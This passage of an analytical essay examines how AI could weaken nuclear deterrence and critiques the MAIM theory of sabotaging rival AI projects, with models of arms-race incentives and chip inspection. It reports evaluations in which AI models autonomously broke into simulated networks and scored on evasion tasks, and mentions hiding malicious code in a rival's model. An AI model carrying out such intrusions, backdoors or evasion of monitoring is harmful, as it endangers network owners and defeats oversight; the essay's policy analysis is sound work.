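Weapons that survive an attack still have to get past missile defences. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch from Russia or China, track perhaps hundreds of missiles and hit them in flight. AI could speed up these steps and help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on the decoys, which rivals hide or falsify. Winter-Levy put the cost of one system under discussion in the United States at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and said it might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

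Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that expense, more than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals without the same AI would still pay the old prices for new missiles. Wohlstetter also compared bombers and missiles by cost.

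Pimpale's own figures make it look difficult to build interceptors cheaply enough. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, and the advantage reverses when the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. He also examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration take up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would make their products only two to three times cheaper, so most of the remaining saving would have to come from parts and factory work. He gives some reason to expect savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

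Submarines, trucks and silos protect missiles in different ways, so an attacker needs a different method against each. But all the missiles depend on an order to fire, which may make command systems the most rewarding target for AI. Winter-Levy saw the greatest uncertainty there. He thought that AI could do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, but that AI-assisted hacking might disable early warning or delay an order while other attacks went ahead. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack warning systems outright, but he expects AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has done, to help attackers confuse or slow those systems.

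An attacker would need long-term access to some of the world's best-protected networks, and discovery could start a war. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real networks beforehand. Even cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

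Even so, some people might take the risk. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

### Four warheads out of 200

If an attack destroyed 98 per cent of a force of 200 warheads, four would remain, enough to devastate four cities. Submarines make the attacker's task harder because, according to Winter-Levy, each may carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the chance of destroying all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A tracking method that worked on every submarine would raise that chance, but a single countermeasure could then defeat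 it everywhere.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike, but only if few warheads survived. If four survive and interceptors stop each one independently with a probability of 0.8, the chance of stopping them all is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If 20 survive, it falls to about 0.01. An attacker would therefore need both a very effective first strike and very effective missile defence.

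Winter-Levy described a long dispute about how much this matters. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long followed the doctrine of damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

That difference becomes dangerous when each side fears attack by the other. Suppose a leader fears an attack by all 200 warheads and measures damage only by the number that arrive. If a first strike would leave four warheads to retaliate, striking first looks better once the chance of being attacked exceeds 4/200, or 2 per cent. If the strike had a one-in-five chance of going wrong and leaving 100 warheads, the expected number left would rise to about 23, and the threshold to nearly 12 per cent.

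Much therefore depends on whether leaders would trust an AI system's account of where the weapons were. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of every Chinese weapon with complete certainty, when nobody could test the attack in advance. But Horowitz expects people to trust new AI too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before experience makes their expectations realistic. A leader in the first period might believe a false assurance that a strike would destroy every weapon.

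### Reacting to a threat that may not exist

A government may have to respond to a rival's AI without knowing what that AI can do. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible, but software that gets more out of existing intelligence might leave no sign, as Winter-Levy pointed out. Submarines and silos also take years to build. A government that waited for proof that its weapons were vulnerable could act too late, so it has reason to act on a forecast that may be wrong.

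Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI because defenders would have time to respond. They are less confident about a sudden leap, in which AI improved faster than governments could adapt and left a rival exposed for months or years. Even then, the attacker would also need time to test new systems and rewrite its war plans.

Defenders' responses can themselves be dangerous. Pimpale expects rivals to react before anyone has finished building the systems he describes, by enlarging their arsenals, shortening the time for decisions or sabotaging the leader's AI projects. Others have developed the idea of sabotage into a strategy of mutual deterrence. The roundtable *Introduction* published with Horowitz's article adds that governments might adopt launch on warning (firing before enemy warheads land) or give field commanders advance authority to fire. Both make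 retaliation harder to prevent and a mistaken war more likely. Soldiers who drive mobile launchers faster to avoid detection will also have more accidents.

Horowitz concludes that AI's effect on stability depends largely on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A government that trusts its submarines can keep slow, familiar procedures for warning and launch, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States does.

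Russia fits this pattern less well, since it has a large and varied arsenal but has shown more interest than others in nuclear-armed drones. Horowitz attributes this to its weaker conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He treats the link between confidence and caution as a prediction that has yet to be tested. If he is right, AI surveillance could do harm even if it never made a disarming strike possible, because a state that lost confidence in its weapons might automate them.

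### Letting a machine retaliate

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the link to the leadership had failed, the system gave an officer in a protected bunker authority to fire. Russia reportedly still maintains it. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

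Goldstein and Salib consider a more extreme version, which would launch unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals to stop it. This reverses the fail-safe rule for bombers, which turned back unless they received an order to continue. Such a system would allow retaliation even if the leadership were lost, but a broken transmitter could start a war.

A false alarm could also start one if a machine fired on warning alone. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

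1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31.

Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. In a crisis that raises the chance to one in a thousand, about nine in ten will be real, so the same alarm deserves a very different response. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a malfunction. The Soviet retaliation system Perimeter reduced the danger of acting on a false alarm by requiring evidence of an explosion and leaving the final step to a person.

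Better AI might recognise false alarms sooner and give leaders more time, as Horowitz acknowledges. But engineers have no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they must use simulations. Keeping a person in charge may not help much if that person trusts the machine. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

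Kimball similarly argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI may shorten the time for judgement and give commanders a list of options that leaves out the best one. He considers keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about using nuclear weapons. But a person could formally make the decision while relying on AI for nearly everything they know about the attack.

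A government might also automate its weapons to make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three British survey experiments about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit nuclear threat that left the decision either to Vladimir Putin or to an automated system. The first study surveyed 800 members of the public. The second surveyed about 1,060 and dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third surveyed 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw both kinds of threat in random order.

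In the first study, respondents who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other threat, and were more opposed to defying it. In the second study, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both threats, yet were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest".

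These experiments tested whether automation helps an aggressor keep what it has seized, so they provide little evidence about whether automation would deter a first strike. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rivals that the threat was real and the system was on, probably without showing them the code.

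## Would threats of sabotage between AI projects deter as nuclear retaliation does?

A government that fears what a rival's AI could do to its nuclear weapons might try to stop the rival from building that AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a theory of deterrence based on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

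Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens them, and expect a state that foresees this to hold back. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if the state lost control of it. Rivals could carry out sabotage because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and companies with weak security.

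"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of sabotage that rises from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. It presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the default that already exists among the leading AI powers. But it cautions that governments must maintain MAIM by making clear what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and eventually inspecting one another's projects. The paper uses concepts that Wohlstetter helped to establish, but its bibliography omits him, though it lists Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who popularised the idea of an escalation ladder.

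Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. As with Wohlstetter's six hurdles, the chances multiply:

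0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the middle one counts only attacks that take place, so it leaves out threats that succeed without an attack. Still, a one-in-four chance is much too low to call the default.

### Data centres as cities

As nuclear deterrence developed, each side came to protect its weapons and leave its cities exposed. MAIM asks states to leave their data centres exposed too. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warned against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that a government that favours MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into its projects and disable them without using missiles.

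Under MAIM, a data centre therefore corresponds to a city in nuclear deterrence. Missiles correspond to the saboteur's means of attack, such as stolen passwords, hidden malware or an agent on the staff. Leaving data centres open to sabotage is closer to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which kept cities open to attack, than to anything Wohlstetter recommended.

Sabotage also has a different purpose from nuclear retaliation, since it prevents an advance rather than punishing an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and say that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it offers reliable retaliation or whether victims can identify their attacker. They are right that an anonymous saboteur can still wreck a project. But while a country with a second-strike capability can wait, a saboteur has to act before the rival has superintelligence. The saboteur therefore has reason to act on doubtful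 evidence, like the gunman in Wohlstetter's duel.

Prevention may also be too mild a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argued that halting a programme costs about as much as losing it to sabotage, so a state may as well try. Say that success is worth 1,000 and sabotage would cost 50. If *q* is the chance of escaping sabotage, trying pays when

*q* × 1,000 > (1 − *q*) × 50,

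or when *q* is above about 5 per cent. If failure instead brought nuclear retaliation costing 10,000, *q* would have to exceed 91 per cent. The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the less a threat to its data centres will deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Sabotage could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. A refusal to negotiate would also show its rivals how hostile it was. They doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected this response. They make a reasonable case that sabotage would slow a race, but this is a weaker claim than that the threat of sabotage would prevent one.

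### Could saboteurs still get in?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not test MAIM against Wohlstetter's hurdles. The first question in such a test is whether the means of sabotage would still work after the other side had taken countermeasures.

Recent tests suggest that breaking into networks is getting easier. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The full report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded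 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Wohlstetter worried about an attacker who could cancel a dollar of bombers for ten cents, and the ratio could favour the attacker even more when the target is a data centre, which can cost billions.

But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Ruining a training run is also a different task from breaking into an office network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Covert sabotage depends on going unnoticed, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 52 per cent on evasion tasks, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

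The owner of a data centre can also run such a model against its own network and close the gaps it finds. The country ahead in AI will probably have the best model for this, while MAIM needs the country behind to be able to break in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full protection would take so much time and effort that the leader would lose ground, and that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Their answer may hold for some years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects came to resist hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which it calls dangerously unstable.

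### Noticing in time

A saboteur must also be able to tell when a rival's AI project is becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. The political scientist Erica Lonergan, in her essay for Perry World House, doubts that a state can make a clear threat against a capability when it can't yet describe that capability and has no reliable sign that a rival is close to it. She thinks threats against particular uses of AI would work better, though she allows that threatening data centres, power supplies and chips might influence a rival.

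Delaney points out that a leader could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seems worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all the research that produces the next AI systems. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly notes that uncertainty about what would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft still restrains Russia.

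In both cases, though, everyone would know that something had happened. A power cut is obvious, and radar can detect an aircraft crossing a border. But rivals might not notice a company moving from mostly automated to fully automated research, because it might occupy the same buildings and draw the same power as before. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far. But even if covert sabotage did the intended damage, the rival might mistake it for an ordinary fault and miss the warning.

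A government also needs time to respond. The researcher David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If spies took two months to be confident, leaders a month to decide and saboteurs a month to act, the response would take four months. That would leave plenty of time in a recursion lasting a year, but a recursion lasting three months would end before the attack.

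### Damage that lasts

A bomber destroyed on the ground can't be recovered, but a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart an interrupted training run from the last saved version. A cyberattack that only stops the run may therefore cause little delay. Chips and power stations are harder to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Losing that supply would also make a backup less useful, because a developer still needs enormous numbers of chips to put a saved model to work on research.

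The effects of covert tampering could last longer than those of an interruption. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust the model for military work. Every later copy could carry the same flaw. The most extreme attack he lists is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years.

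The most reliable ways to cause a long delay are also among the most likely to start a war. Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their second-strike forces could also discourage a missile strike on a data centre.

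Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the AI race creates a danger of escalation with or without MAIM. A country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives governments smaller steps to take first. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world instead of an unregulated race. But the smaller steps reduce the danger only if they work. If hacking fails, a frightened government has to choose between a missile strike and letting its rival go ahead.

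### A race without a second strike

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker conclusion with a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy AGI. David Tan, a finance researcher, first describes a nuclear standoff for comparison. *V* is the value of winning, *π* the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the cost of the disaster if it does not, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. Striking is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* on average, while waiting is worth nothing, because both sides simply survive. Striking therefore pays only if *V* exceeds

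*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 5, a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 17. If the enemy protects its weapons so well that the chance falls to 10 per cent, the prize must exceed 950, which illustrates Wohlstetter's case for second-strike capability.

In the AGI race, *V* is the value of AGI and *π* the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. *D* is now a catastrophe that strikes both countries if the AGI is unsafe, whichever of them deployed it. A state that waits while its rival deploys gets none of the prize and still runs the risk of catastrophe. Since (1 − *π*)*D* appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels, and the threshold becomes

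*V** = *I*/*π*.

With a 10 per cent chance of safety, each state deploys AGI if *V* exceeds 50, but deploying is worth more than having nobody deploy only if *V* exceeds 950. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 9,050 and the lower one stays at 50.

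Tan concludes that the AGI race, unlike the nuclear standoff, has no credible second strike. But he models an unusually calm nuclear standoff, in which waiting brings no losses. If a leader expected to lose 90 on average by waiting, because the enemy might strike first, the nuclear threshold would also fall from 950 to 50. Tan's AGI race has the same structure as Wohlstetter's gun duel.

His result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything, though a modest share for the loser would make little difference. Tan's more general threshold is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), where *S* is the loser's share of the prize. At a 10 per cent chance of safety, a share of one-fifth raises the threshold only from 50 to 83, and two-fifths raises it to 250. The suicide region disappears when the loser's share reaches about 49 per cent.

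The result would change much more if the loser could hit back. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear warhead, and thinks China might never fall far behind if it could copy or steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could grow very quickly once AI did the research. The question remains open, but the answer matters greatly in Tan's model. If the loser could impose an expected cost of 20 on the winner alone, that cost would not cancel, and with *S* at zero the threshold would rise from 50 to 250. Tan assumes the loser is helpless, so his model is not evidence that a second strike is impossible.

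Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. He mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins, provided that the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. MAIM is meant to make waiting safe again after a race has started. If a state could count on sabotage to stop its rival four times in five, its expected loss from waiting would fall from 90 to 18, and its threshold for deploying would rise from 50 to 770. If sabotage worked only one time in five, the threshold would be 230. Reliable sabotage could therefore stabilize the race even in Tan's model, but sabotage that usually failed would leave most of the suicide region.

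### Inspecting the race

Each side would find waiting easier if it could see that the other was not about to win. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI with less risk of surprise. Wohlstetter objected to "open skies" because a camera could not photograph an intention. A large training run is easier to watch than a missile force that is always ready, because it needs a lot of equipment and power. Monitors would still need records from the chips to know what the equipment was doing.

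Those records could also reveal secrets. Mark Daley compares the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. With AI, an inspector who learns enough to confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to break into it. That would make sabotage easier, which MAIM's supporters might welcome but the data centre's owner probably wouldn't. Daley also notes that a front-runner that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. Inspection is therefore hardest to agree on in the winner-takes-all race that Tan describes.

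Special chips might reveal less. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used without outsiders having to trust its owner. Two rival blocs could each supply one of a pair of these processors, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart perhaps one chip in 1,000 to look for tampering. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be

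1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If inspectors sampled one chip in 1,000 at random, their chance of finding at least one of 10,000 altered chips would be above 99.99 per cent. A secret project to train a powerful model would need a great many chips, so sampling has a good chance of exposing it. But Onni Aarne and James Petrie note that a thief might need only one altered device to extract a finished model, and sampling would miss that device 999 times in 1,000. Inspectors would also have to find chips made in secret without the special processor, so the proposal includes a register of chip factories and help from intelligence agencies.

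Even reliable inspection could make the last stage of a race more dangerous. Tan expects a state that knows its rival is far behind to take its time over safety. But a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, and under MAIM it might attack instead. Tan would therefore combine inspection with a treaty to share the gains from AGI. On the same figures for *D* and *I*, if the chance of safety were 90 per cent, the loser would need 40 per cent of those gains to have no incentive to rush. A leader confident of winning would have to promise that share in advance.
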